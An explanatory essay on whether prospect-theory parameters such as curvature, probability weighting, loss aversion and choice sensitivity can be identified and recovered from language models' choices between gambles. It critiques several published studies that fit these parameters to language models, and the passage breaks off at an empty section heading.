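# Can prospect-theory parameters be recovered from language model choices?

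## Prospect theory, noisy choice and what it means to recover a parameter

Prospect theory is a mathematical model of how people choose between risky options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory, and the usual form today comes from their *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Its parameters describe how quickly extra money loses its appeal, how the chooser distorts stated probabilities, and how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Researchers now also fit these equations to large language models' choices between gambles, and report the resulting numbers as the language model's attitude to risk. Those numbers are meaningful only if the choices are enough to determine them, and checking that takes some algebra and a simulation.

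### One choice, worked through

Suppose someone can choose between $40 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays $50 on average, so an expected-value maximiser, which always takes the option with the higher average payoff, would take the toss. Many people would take the $40. Prospect theory offers two explanations, which can both be true. These people may value $100 less than two and a half times as much as $40, and they may give a 50% chance a weight of less than one half.

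The value function handles the money:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

The exponent α is the value curvature. When α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. Loss aversion, λ, is the factor by which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

A second function turns stated probabilities into decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman's has one parameter:

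w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. At the values people typically show, small probabilities weigh more than they should and moderate and large ones less. A popular rival comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, who derived it from axioms about preference:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

This curve crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, about 0.37, whatever γ is. Prelec's two-parameter form frees the crossing point:

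w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ).

Here γ sets the shape of the curve and δ sets its elevation, but a larger δ lowers the curve. With γ at 0.65, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.45 when δ is 1 and 0.39 when δ is 1.2.

A gamble with one prize x at probability p then has the value V = w(p)v(x). If the gamble pays either x or a smaller gain y, the chooser treats y as certain and weights only the extra value of x, so the value is V = v(y) + w(p)[v(x) − v(y)]. In a mixed gamble, which has a possible gain and a possible loss, the value of each outcome is multiplied by its own weight, and V is the sum of the two products.

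Tversky and Kahneman reported median estimates of 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ and 0.61 for γ (0.69 on the loss side). With these estimates, the coin toss's $100 prize has a value of 100^0.88 = 57.5 and the 50% chance has a weight of 0.421, so the toss is worth 24.2. The sure $40 is worth slightly more, at 40^0.88 = 25.7. Converting 24.2 back into money gives about $37, which is the toss's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser finds equally good. The median certainty equivalent in their data was $36.

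Those medians come from 25 graduate students, who compared 56 gambles, all gains or all losses, with lists of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. A few further problems involved mixed gambles. When the students saw the same gamble again in a later session, their certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model "problematic" and emphasized the qualitative pattern. Later work has nevertheless treated the medians as a standard for comparison. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses 2.25 and 0.88 as the human benchmark for language models.

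### Adding noise

As it stands, the theory predicts that our chooser takes the $40 every time, but people are less consistent. Stott's *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* collects eight studies that gave people the same pair of gambles more than once, and they typically reversed their choice 10 to 30% of the time. Whether someone wavers can depend on the amounts at stake. In a 1951 experiment that Stott reproduces, one participant always refused a bet with a one-third chance of winning 7 cents and a two-thirds chance of losing 5, always accepted it when the prize was 16 cents, and sometimes accepted it when the prize was in between.

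A choice rule has to supply this wavering, because the value equations contain none. The usual one is the logit rule:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−φ[V(A) − V(B)])).

Choice sensitivity, φ, sets how strongly choices depend on differences in value. Let A be the coin toss and B the sure $40, so that the difference in value is 24.2 − 25.7, or about −1.5. The chooser then takes the toss 18% of the time at φ = 1, 46% of the time at φ = 0.1, which is close to indifference, and about once in three million choices at φ = 10.

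Other functions could be used. Stott fitted 256 combinations of value, weighting and choice functions to 90 choices from each of 96 people. The most predictive combination was a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter weighting function and the logit choice rule. His median α was 0.19, far below 0.88. He suggested that larger stakes, incentives and a different set of gambles might explain the gap, which is a reason to be wary of treating any one set of parameter estimates as the human standard.

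| Parameter | Also written | Median in Tversky and Kahneman | Expected-value maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, value curvature | σ | 0.88 | 1 |
| γ, weighting shape | α in Prelec | 0.61 gains, 0.69 losses | 1 |
| δ, weighting elevation | β in Prelec | absent from their function | 1 |
| λ, loss aversion | | 2.25 | 1 |
| φ, choice sensitivity | β | not estimated | no noise (φ grows without limit) |

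### A language model as the subject

Researchers can give a language model the same gamble many times and count how often it chooses each option, without the fatigue that would affect a person. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, queried each of 20 language models ten times per prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, took 35 pairs of lotteries from an established economics experiment and sampled each pair 256 times, which gave 8,960 choices per condition.

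When a language model's weights are public, researchers can compute its choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them by counting repeated choices. Before it emits a token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is its logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The odds of "A" over "B" are therefore exp((u_A − u_B)/τ). Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a logit choice rule. The rule describes how the software produces a one-token answer, whereas applying it to human subjects requires an assumption about hidden noise.

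The experimenter sets the temperature, and halving it doubles φ, so a language model's apparent decisiveness partly reflects that setting. The exactness also covers only the step from logits to tokens. Nothing in the architecture forces the gap between two logits to be proportional to a difference in prospect-theory value, and Buchanan and Foster treat the link between logits and stable preferences as something to test. When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the logits at the final token depend on that reasoning, so one has to sample whole answers and count how often the model chooses each option.

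### Fitting

Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the parameter values under which the observed choices would have been most probable. If the chooser picked option A in k of n presentations of gamble i, the log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ [k_i ln P_i + (n_i − k_i) ln(1 − P_i)],

where P_i is the probability that the equations give for choosing A, and the sum runs over the gamble set, the full list of choice problems. A computer adjusts α, γ, λ and φ until ln L stops rising. For scale, in Stott's experiment a coin-flipping model scores 90 × ln 0.5 = −62.4, and a model that predicts every choice with certainty scores 0.

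Suppose a language model takes our coin toss 3 times out of 10. With the other parameters at Tversky and Kahneman's medians, φ = 1 gives a log-likelihood of −6.50 and φ = 0.1 gives −6.66. The data favour φ = 1 by odds of only about 1.2 to 1, so they barely distinguish two sensitivities that differ tenfold. If the model instead takes the toss 77 times out of 256, nearly the same proportion, the odds rise to roughly 50 to 1.

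### Identifiable, estimable, and true of the chooser

The search always returns numbers. Whether anyone should believe them depends on three separate things.

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data from the given gamble set would determine it uniquely. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for systems biology, calls this structural identifiability and treats it as a minimum requirement. Prospect theory can easily fail it. If a gamble set contains only gains, λ does not affect the predictions, so it could take any value. If the set contains only losses, λ multiplies the values of both options, and the logit choice probabilities depend on λ and φ only through their product. A chooser with λ = 2 and φ = 1 then has the same choice probabilities as one with λ = 1 and φ = 2, so collecting more choices would not distinguish them.

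Ge and colleagues ran into this problem because they framed their gambles as either gains or losses, and the loss choices alone could not separate λ from φ. Adding the gain choices helps only if we assume that φ is the same for both, and even then "loss aversion" just means being more decisive about losses than about gains. For several reasoning-trained language models, both parameter estimates reached 1,000, the upper limit the researchers had set for the search. An estimate at such a limit, called a boundary estimate, usually means that the data did not determine the value.

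A parameter is estimable, which is a stricter standard, if a realistic amount of data determines it with useful precision. Preston and colleagues call this practical identifiability. One way to check it is to fix the parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot the best log-likelihood. A completely flat top means the parameter is not identifiable. A shallow hump means it is identifiable but these data estimate it imprecisely, often because the likelihood has a ridge, a line of parameter combinations that fit almost equally well. Predictions can still be excellent, so a good fit is weak evidence that any single parameter is right. In the loss-only case, for example, the data may determine φλ precisely, and φλ is all one needs to predict the next loss choice.

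Prospect theory may not describe the chooser. Wang and colleagues checked this before interpreting their estimates. They required an average error of at most 0.20 in predicted choice probabilities and a McFadden R² (the fraction of the gap between coin-flipping and perfect prediction that the fitted model closes) of at least 0.10. Two of seven language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, failed both tests. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory was the best-fitting choice model for eight of nine language models, but none of the choice models fitted the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, well.

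A low R² can mean noisy choices as well as a wrong theory. A chooser that follows prospect theory exactly, but takes our coin toss 46% of the time because φ is low, would produce an R² below 0.01 on that gamble. Wang and colleagues also fixed φ at 1 in effect, because their choice rule had no free φ, so some of the misfit may come from that restriction. Meeting such thresholds proves little about the parameters either. Qwen2.5-7B met both criteria with a λ of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues describe as a boundary value.

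### Parameter recovery

The standard way to check a fitting procedure is to run it on a chooser whose parameters are already known. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes how to do this, and the steps for prospect theory are as follows.

1. Choose true values, say α = 0.88, γ = 0.61, λ = 2.25 and φ = 1.
2. Take the gamble set from the actual study, compute P(A) for every gamble, and draw simulated choices with those probabilities, as many per gamble as the study collected.
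3. Fit the equations to the simulated choices, exactly as one would fit real ones, and write down the estimates.
4. Repeat many times, then move to other true values, covering the range that real fits have produced.

The comparison covers bias, spread and two kinds of correlation. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Spread is how far the estimates scatter around their own average. Even an unbiased estimate of λ is no use for describing one language model if it can land anywhere between 0.5 and 6. Many papers report the correlation between true and recovered values, but this can mislead on its own, since a procedure that doubled every λ would still give a correlation of 1. The second correlation is between the estimates of different parameters. If the true α and φ varied independently but the recovered ones rise and fall together, the fit is offsetting errors in one with errors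 in the other.

Parameter recovery depends on the range of true values as well as on the procedure. In Wilson and Collins's example, a simple learning task with 1,000 choices per simulated subject, choice sensitivity was recovered best when its true value was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both sensitivity and the other parameter were worse. Very high sensitivities are hard to tell apart because they all produce nearly deterministic choices.

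Parameters can also be hard to recover in models of inter-temporal choice, which describe how people choose between sooner and later payments. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) tested 11 such models in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*. Recovery ranged from excellent to very poor, depending on the model and the choices offered, and estimates for the same person from different sets of choices generally correlated weakly. They concluded that many published estimates are probably unreliable.

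Wilson and Collins stress that passing a recovery test shows only the best case, because the simulated chooser obeys the equations by construction and a real one may not. Failing is more informative, because if a set of gambles does not let us recover the parameters of a chooser that follows prospect theory exactly, it will not let us recover those of a language model.

Researchers could interpret the published numbers in three ways. The first is that a well-fitting estimate measures a language model's preferences, much as it would a person's. The second is that the parameters are too entangled to interpret individually. Ge and colleagues, for example, found that two versions of the theory fitted the same human choices about equally well, even though α was 0.04 in one and 0.87 in the other. The third is that the entanglement comes from poor gamble sets and weak estimation, and that better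 gambles, together with methods such as hierarchical estimation, which fits many choosers jointly, can separate the parameters.

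## The case for reading fitted values as a language model's risk preferences

Economists routinely infer people's risk preferences from their choices between lotteries, and the case for doing the same with language models rests on that practice. On this view, a preference is a compact summary of choices. Saying that a chooser has an α of 0.6 means only that it chooses as though x dollars were worth x^0.6, and requires no further fact about its feelings or wealth. If the equations predict a language model's choices and the data determine the parameters tightly, the estimate is as legitimate as one fitted to a person's choices.

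A language model is in some ways a better subject than a person because it can make many more choices. Stott's participants made 90 choices each, and Wang and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many from each language model. With 256 answers to the same question, the standard error of the choice share is at most about three percentage points, a precision that can't be achieved with a human subject.

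Buchanan and Foster make a careful recent version of this argument. They tested which axioms of rational choice each language model satisfied before estimating its risk aversion, with choice sensitivity as a free parameter. Their utility function, the average return minus a penalty for risk, is simpler than prospect theory's. The penalty was positive and statistically significant for every language model they tested, and they concluded that all of them are risk-averse.

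### Three answers, three parameters

To fit prospect theory itself, researchers have borrowed a set of 35 lottery choices, arranged in three lists, that the economists Tomomi Tanaka, Colin Camerer and Quang Nguyen used in Vietnam and published in 2010. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave a version with smaller payoffs to ChatGPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

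In every row of the first list, option A pays $20 with a 30% chance and $5 otherwise. Option B pays a larger prize with a 10% chance and $2 otherwise, and the prize grows from $34 in the first row to $850 in the fourteenth. A typical chooser takes A in the early rows and switches to B further down. The switch point depends on both how the chooser values large prizes and how it weights a 10% chance. The second list works the same way but with likelier prizes (90% for A and 70% for B), and the third has seven pairs of mixed gambles.

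Jia and colleagues asked each model for the last row in each list at which it would choose A, and ran the whole procedure 300 times per model. They found the ranges of α and γ that would produce the first two switches, took the midpoints, and then used the third switch to find λ. The table reports the exponent, which is one minus their σ.

| | α | γ (Prelec) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4-Turbo | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
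| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| Human comparison sample | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

The paper interprets these average fitted values as the models' attitudes toward risk. It describes all three models as risk-averse and loss-averse, and reports that Claude and Gemini overweighted small probabilities, as people do, while ChatGPT underweighted them. It also suggests that ChatGPT might be the better choice for giving safe, predictable information.

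The method cannot support reading the fitted values as risk preferences, because it determines three parameters from three answers and has no data left to test whether prospect theory describes the model at all. A program that picked rows at random would also have been given values for α, γ and λ. Jia and colleagues warned that applying prospect theory's value function without first checking it risks circular reasoning, but they reported no measure of fit.

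Claude's exceptional loss aversion, a λ of 6.32, comes largely from converting the last answer the prompt allowed into the midpoint of a very wide interval. The prompt allowed answers from 1 to 6 on the third list. Nearly all of Claude's runs gave an α of about 0.695, and at that α an answer of 6 fits any λ from 4.8 to 13.5, with a midpoint of about 9.2. An answer of 4 puts λ between 2.3 and 3.7, with a midpoint of 2.97. Those midpoints match the highest and lowest values that Jia and colleagues report for Claude, 9.16 and 2.97, and the mean and standard deviation imply that about half the runs ended on 6.

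Jia and colleagues also randomly assigned the models demographic identities. ChatGPT's average α rose from 0.40 to 0.74 and its average γ fell from 1.18 to 0.85, which they read as changes in risk aversion and probability weighting, respectively. Putting those averages back into the equations suggests that only one answer changed much. The prize that makes B as good as A fell from about $1,000 to about $90 in the first list but stayed at about $31 in the second.

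### Loss aversion on instruction

Yee and Koh (2026) take a bolder position in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*. They compare a language model to a thermometer, which measures heat without replicating it, and propose inducing a parameter through the prompt, then checking that it behaves as it should. They gave four language models the profiles of different kinds of investor and offered them coin tosses with one outcome a gain of some amount and the other a loss of $100.

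Under a "rational" profile, the loss-aversion coefficient λ was 1.12 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.18 for GPT-4o, 1.46 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with a human benchmark of 2.25. A loss-averse profile raised these values to between 2.10 and 3.00.

Yee and Koh judge an estimate by more than its fit. A stronger profile should raise the parameter, the reachable range should include or approach the human value, repeated measurements should agree, and estimates from different tasks should be related as theory predicts. On the last point, λ from the coin tosses correlated at 0.42 with the tendency to sell winning investments and keep losing ones. This is the right kind of evidence because a real trait should show up in more than one task.

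The baseline, however, uses the rational profile, which describes an analytical investor who decides by expected value. A model that followed this profile perfectly would have a λ of 1, so the figures from 1.12 to 1.90 show how far each model deviated from an instruction and are poor evidence of what it would prefer without one. The correlation of 0.42 pools all the profiles, and a profile that describes losses as particularly painful could raise both measures by itself.

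The estimate of λ also depends on the curvature, α. Suppose G is the smallest gain for which the model accepts the toss, and the two halves of the toss get equal weight. Then G^α = λ × 100^α, so λ = (G/100)^α. A model that first accepts at $190 has a λ of 1.90 if α is 1, but 1.38 if α is 0.5. Yee and Koh measured eight behavioural parameters, but not curvature. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, a conference version by Yee and Sharma, gives the same range for λ and makes a more modest claim, that language models may serve as adjustable agents in economic simulations. For that use, a prompt must affect choices predictably, which is easier to establish than a correct λ.

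### Thousands of choices and a test of fit

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) set out to challenge this view, but their paper, *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, later retitled *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, provides the best evidence for it. They used the same lists with the larger payoffs and asked about each of the 35 pairs separately, so a model could contradict itself.

Wang and colleagues shuffled the lotteries, kept the model's recent decisions in the prompt, set the temperature to 0.7 and told the models to answer without reasoning. They say that nearly all models, if allowed to reason, calculate the expected values and choose the higher one, whereas they wanted to measure the risk attitude behind a quick decision. For the same reason, they gave the models no persona to play. This is a fair defence, but it limits the estimates to answers given without reasoning, which many users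 will never see.

The table gives their estimates for five language models, with 95% intervals in brackets. Their thresholds for the last two columns are an error of at most 0.20 and an R² of at least 0.10.

| | α | γ | λ | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 (0.578–0.592) | 0.753 (0.740–0.767) | 0.010 (0.010–0.125) | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 (0.526–0.543) | 0.577 (0.565–0.590) | 0.570 (0.453–0.688) | 0.155 | 0.132 |
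| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 (0.415–0.445) | 3.645 (3.501–3.783) | 0.010 (0.010–0.584) | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 (0.495–0.511) | 0.896 (0.875–0.919) | 1.909 (1.801–2.013) | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 (0.591–0.605) | 0.867 (0.851–0.884) | 1.213 (1.133–1.295) | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Human reference | 0.670 | 0.685 | 2.630 | | |

The paper also tested GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash but reported no intervals for either. GPT-5-Mini met both thresholds with a λ of 4.000, the upper limit of the search.

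Among these models, Qwen2.5-32B provides the strongest case for reading fitted values as risk preferences. It passes both tests and its intervals are narrow. Its parameters are also plausible, with moderate curvature, mild overweighting of small probabilities and slight loss aversion.

Even here the fit is weaker than the thresholds make it look. If the equations were exactly right, sampling error with 256 samples per lottery would make the observed shares differ from the predicted ones by at most about 0.025 on average. Qwen2.5-32B's average difference is 0.161, more than six times that, which is too large to be due to chance. The fitted equations are therefore wrong about this model in some systematic way, though they may still be a useful approximation.

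The R² threshold is also easy to meet. *Discrete choice models' ρ2* (Mokhtarian, 2016) discusses the two usual benchmarks, one that gives every option the same probability and one that predicts each option's overall share. Wang and colleagues used the equal-probability benchmark. Suppose a model picks the safer option 70% of the time regardless of the amounts. A rule that predicts "70% safe" for every lottery contains no risk attitude, yet it scores 0.12 against their benchmark and passes. It would score zero against the overall-share benchmark.

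Something like this seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-7B, which has by far the smallest error in the table. Its γ of 3.645 gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.00025, so the long-shot prize hardly affects the predictions. With these values, the equations predict that the model takes the safer option 67% of the time in every row of the first list, whether the long-shot prize is $68 or $1,700. Since the average error is under five percentage points, the real choices must also have varied fairly little from row to row. The simplest description is that the model barely responded to the prize. Prospect theory can fit that pattern only with an extreme γ, and the fit statistics count the result as a good fit.

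### The bootstrap as a recovery test at one point

Wang and colleagues computed their intervals with a parametric bootstrap, which is parameter recovery using the fitted values as the only set of true values. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the refitted estimates.

Wang and colleagues present their bootstrap only as a source of confidence intervals, but they have in effect published recovery results for five language models. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, uses the same method explicitly as a recovery check, treating the fitted parameters of 73 participants as the true values.

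Most of the intervals are narrow, extending about 0.01 either side of the estimate for α and usually 0.01 to 0.02 for γ. For Qwen2.5-32B, they are centred almost exactly on the values that generated the data, so there is no sign of bias. A supporter of this reading can fairly claim that if Qwen2.5-32B obeyed these equations with these parameter values, this experiment would have recovered the parameters.

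Loss aversion (λ) is harder to recover. Its intervals are several times wider, and for Qwen2.5-7B the baseline interval runs from 0.010 to 0.584. The estimates become less precise in later rounds, where Wang and colleagues replaced the percentages with phrases such as "somewhat likely". In two of those rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's interval runs from 0.010 to 4.000, the whole range they allowed.

The choices barely constrain λ because α fell to its lower limit of 0.010 in both rounds. At that α, the size of a loss hardly matters. Before multiplying by λ, a $4 loss has a value of 1.014 and a $21 loss has a value of 1.031. Both options in the third list carry a loss, so λ adds almost the same penalty to each, and moving λ from one end of its range to the other changes the predicted choices by less than one percentage point. The published estimate of λ was 4.000 in both rounds, which would look like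 strong loss aversion without the bootstrap interval, but the interval shows that the estimate should not be interpreted.

### What the narrow intervals leave out

Like any recovery test, the bootstrap assumes that choices follow prospect theory. Llama-3.1-8B's interval for α, 0.578 to 0.592, is among the narrowest in the table, yet the fitted equations miss its choice probabilities by 33 percentage points on average. The interval describes how precisely one could estimate α for a chooser that obeys prospect theory, which Llama-3.1-8B evidently does not.

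A wrong theory can also produce parameter estimates that look reasonable but are distorted. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that the best model of the choices added to prospect theory a tendency to accept or avoid gambles regardless of the amounts. If a researcher fits plain prospect theory to a chooser with this tendency, it will probably distort the estimates of α and λ. Simulating from plain prospect theory would not reveal the distortion, since the simulated choosers lack the tendency.

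The simulated choices are also independent of one another, but the real ones may not be, because each prompt contained some of the model's earlier decisions. If an early run of safe choices encouraged more of them, 256 answers carry less information than 256 independent draws, and the intervals are too narrow. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* handles this better by resampling whole simulated participants, keeping each one's choices together. Only one estimate of λ in its second study was identifiable, 1.007 for Kimi K2.5, with an interval from 1.002 to 1.029. In most of the other conditions, the choices were too close to deterministic to interpret.

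Success in a recovery test at one set of parameter values also does not automatically carry over to a language model with different parameters, let alone to a different gamble set. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methods study with an application to language models, ran a broader test on 50 simulated data sets with different true parameter values. The 90% intervals for choice sensitivity missed the true value in 5 of the 50, as expected. The other parameters had wider intervals, and their errors were correlated with one another. Even the good result for sensitivity depended on the choice problems and on the prior assumptions about likely values.

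The most serious omission is choice sensitivity, φ. Wang and colleagues fixed it at 1 in the original fit, the simulations and the refits, so the comparison cannot detect any error this introduces. Setting φ to 1 is arbitrary because its meaning depends on the unit of money. If the experimenter recorded the same prizes in cents, every value would be 100^α times as large, or about 16 times at an α of 0.6. To predict the same choices, φ would have to shrink by that factor. If φ is fixed, α, γ and λ have to change instead, even though the choices are the same. Ge and colleagues avoid this by estimating sensitivity along with the other parameters.

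The argument from good fit is therefore weak. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, point out that a close fit doesn't show what else the theory could have fitted or how firmly the data rule out the alternatives. They were criticizing the use of good fits to support theories, but the objection applies more strongly to parameters. To trust an α of 0.598, a reader needs to know that an α of 0.4 or 0.9 would fit clearly worse. The narrow interval shows this only for φ = 1. At a φ of 0.3 or 3, some other α might fit just as well with γ and λ adjusted.

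## How curvature, weighting and noise stand in for one another

Algebra partly determines whether a different α could fit the same choices equally well. Some trade-offs between the parameters are exact, so choices among a whole class of gambles cannot identify them separately. Other trade-offs are approximate, so the parameters are identifiable in principle but sometimes impossible to estimate in practice. These trade-offs are the basis of the second view, that the parameters are too entangled to interpret one at a time.

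### Curvature and probability weighting

Take a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its value is w(p)x^α. The certainty equivalent c has the same value, so c^α = w(p)x^α, and therefore

c = x · w(p)^(1/α).

Curvature (α) and weighting (w) affect what the gamble is worth to a chooser only through w(p)^(1/α), and many pairs of α and w(p) give the same result. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $25 to a chooser with α = 0.5 who gives that chance a weight of 0.5. It is also worth $25 if α is 0.75 and the weight is 0.354, or if α is 1 and the weight is 0.25. The first chooser treats the 50% chance as 50% but values each extra dollar less than the one before, while the last values every dollar equally but treats the 50% chance as 25%.

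Asking about other probabilities might seem to be the remedy. With Prelec's two-parameter weighting function it does not help, because

w(p)^(1/α) = exp(−(δ/α)(−ln p)^γ).

Here α and δ appear only as the ratio δ/α, so doubling both leaves every certainty equivalent unchanged. The three choosers above all have γ = 1 and δ/α = 2, so each values a gamble of this kind at x·p², which is $1 for a 10% chance of $100 and $81 for a 90% chance. Certainty equivalents for these gambles therefore identify γ and δ/α, but not α and δ separately.

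Replacing "otherwise nothing" with a smaller gain y breaks the tie. The certainty equivalent then satisfies

c^α = y^α + w(p)[x^α − y^α].

Here α acts on y but the weight does not, so α and the weight no longer combine into a single quantity. The table gives the same three choosers' certainty equivalents for gambles that pay $100 with a 50% chance and otherwise pay $0, $5 or $50.

| α | δ | Weight of a 50% chance | $100 or $0 | $100 or $5 | $100 or $50 |
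|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.500 | $25.00 | $37.43 | $72.86 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.354 | $25.00 | $31.64 | $66.68 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.250 | $25.00 | $28.75 | $62.50 |

Estimating α requires at least two gambles with the same probability and different lower payoffs, and the answers have to be fairly accurate. With only the gamble that has a $50 lower payoff, many values of α could produce the same certainty equivalent, each with a suitable weight. If the certainty equivalent in the last column is off by $2, the implied α changes by roughly 0.1.

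Very low values of α also cause difficulty because the exponent 1/α magnifies any error in the weight. At α = 0.01, a $100 prize has a certainty equivalent of $37 if its weight is 0.99 and $13 if its weight is 0.98. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), which evaluates four theories of risky choice, sets lower limits on α, γ and δ to keep this calculation stable. The limits make numerical sense, but a search can stop at one of them and produce a boundary estimate.

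### Breaking the tie by assumption

Jia et al. and Wang et al. both used one-parameter weighting functions. Such a function also removes the tie, but by assumption rather than from the data. Prelec's one-parameter version fixes δ at 1, so if the ratio δ/α is 2, α must be 0.5. If this version were fitted to gambles whose lower payoff is zero, it would fit all three choosers in the table perfectly and give each an α of 0.5, which would be wrong for two of them.

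The one-parameter curve is a strong assumption because it leaves a probability of 1/e (about 37%) unchanged. If the chooser obeys the model exactly, the certainty equivalent at that probability alone determines α. A 37% chance of $100 that is worth $20 implies an α of 0.62, and one that is worth $30 implies 0.83. A chooser who is merely pessimistic about all probabilities will therefore appear to have strongly curved values.

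Stott found that the best-performing function for one part of the theory depended on which functions he used for the other parts, and he suggested using simpler functions because they are less likely to interact. Simpler functions can make estimates steadier, but here the steadiness comes from fixing δ and would remain even if the fixed value were wrong.

Noise can also look like probability weighting. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, showed that if a chooser's preferences fluctuate, their average certainty equivalents can mimic weighting even when they don't weight probabilities. Suppose α is 0.5 half the time and 2 the other half, and the chooser always uses the stated probabilities. Their average certainty equivalent is $16 for a 10% chance of $100 and $88 for a 90% chance. A researcher who assumed linear values and no fluctuation would conclude that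 this chooser overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, as prospect theory predicts. Pooling answers from several choosers with different curvatures would have the same effect.

### Curvature and choice sensitivity

In a choice between two options, φ multiplies the difference in value, and the size of that difference depends on α. If both options are worth about m dollars and one is worth d dollars more than the other, the difference in value is roughly αm^(α−1)d, because αm^(α−1) is the slope of the value function at m. The log-odds of choosing the better option are then about

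φ · α · m^(α−1) · d.

At m = 100, the slope of the value function, αm^(α−1), is 0.568 when α is 0.9 and 0.05 when α is 0.5. φ therefore has to be about 11 times larger at the lower α to keep choices equally sensitive to an extra dollar.

This trade-off is only approximate. Changing α also changes which option is better, and the change in φ needed to compensate depends on the stakes, with a factor of 4.5 at $10 and 28 at $1,000. A gamble set with a wide range of payoffs can therefore be used to distinguish the two explanations, provided that φ is the same at every stake.

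The approximation can nevertheless be very close. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022) took two problems from a set that researchers often give to people in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*. In the first, option A pays 18 with a 37% chance and otherwise 41, while option B pays 8 with a 2% chance and otherwise 56. In the second, option C pays 27 with a 76% chance and otherwise 47, while option D pays 29 with a 12% chance and otherwise 45. A risk-averse chooser with α = 0.8 and φ = 0.12 and a risk-seeking chooser with α = 1.2 and φ = 0.0188 both choose B 74% of the time and D 63% of the time.

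In principle, the two choice probabilities determine the two parameters, but it would take tens of thousands of answers to each question to tell these two choosers apart reliably. Olschewski and colleagues call this empirical underidentification. In the terms used here, α and φ are identifiable but not estimable. This is serious because α = 1 divides risk aversion from risk seeking, and we cannot tell from the data which side the chooser is on.

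The trade-off also undermines comparisons of φ between choosers. In another of their examples, a lottery pays 80 or 20 with equal probability, and the alternative is a sure amount 2 below the lottery's certainty equivalent. At φ = 1, a chooser with α = 0.8 takes the lottery 68% of the time and a chooser with α = 1.2 takes it 99% of the time. The second chooser's φ would have to fall to 0.15 for its rate to drop to 68%. A higher φ is therefore poor evidence that one language model chooses more consistently than another, unless their curvatures are similar. Rescaling the values before applying the choice rule can make φ depend less on curvature, but it has other drawbacks.

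### When the choice rule uses ratios

One of the choice rules that Stott tested, which comes from Luce, depends on the ratio of two values instead of the difference between them. It amounts to applying the logit rule to the logarithm of value. For gambles that pay x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the quantity that enters the rule is

φ ln V = φα ln x − φδ(−ln p)^γ.

The choice probabilities depend on the four parameters only through φα, φδ and γ, so choices can identify only these three quantities. For the same γ, a chooser with α = 0.5, δ = 1 and φ = 2 has the same choice probabilities as one with α = 1, δ = 2 and φ = 1. With γ = 1, both choose a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $40 in 38% of choices. Adding noise therefore does not break the earlier tie between α and δ.

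The ordinary logit rule does separate these two choosers, but only by how much more consistent their choices become as the stakes rise, which has little to do with risk. Suppose φ is set separately for each, so that under this rule both still take the $100 gamble 38% of the time. If every payoff is then multiplied by ten, the chooser with α = 0.5 takes the gamble 18% of the time and the chooser with α = 1 takes it 1% of the time, although both still value it at a quarter of its prize. For gambles of this kind, the logit rule therefore estimates curvature from how consistency changes with the stakes, and the estimate describes an attitude to risk only if the rule is right about that relation.

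A low φ may not mean noise either. *Revealed-Preference Inconsistency and Model Misspecification* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi) used portfolio choices from four studies to compare the fitted amount of noise with direct measures of how far the choices violated the axioms of rational choice. The fitted noise partly reflected these violations, but it also reflected systematic behaviour that the paper's utility function could not express. A language model that consistently followed a rule outside prospect theory could receive a low φ for the same reason.

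### Greater curvature can predict more risk-taking

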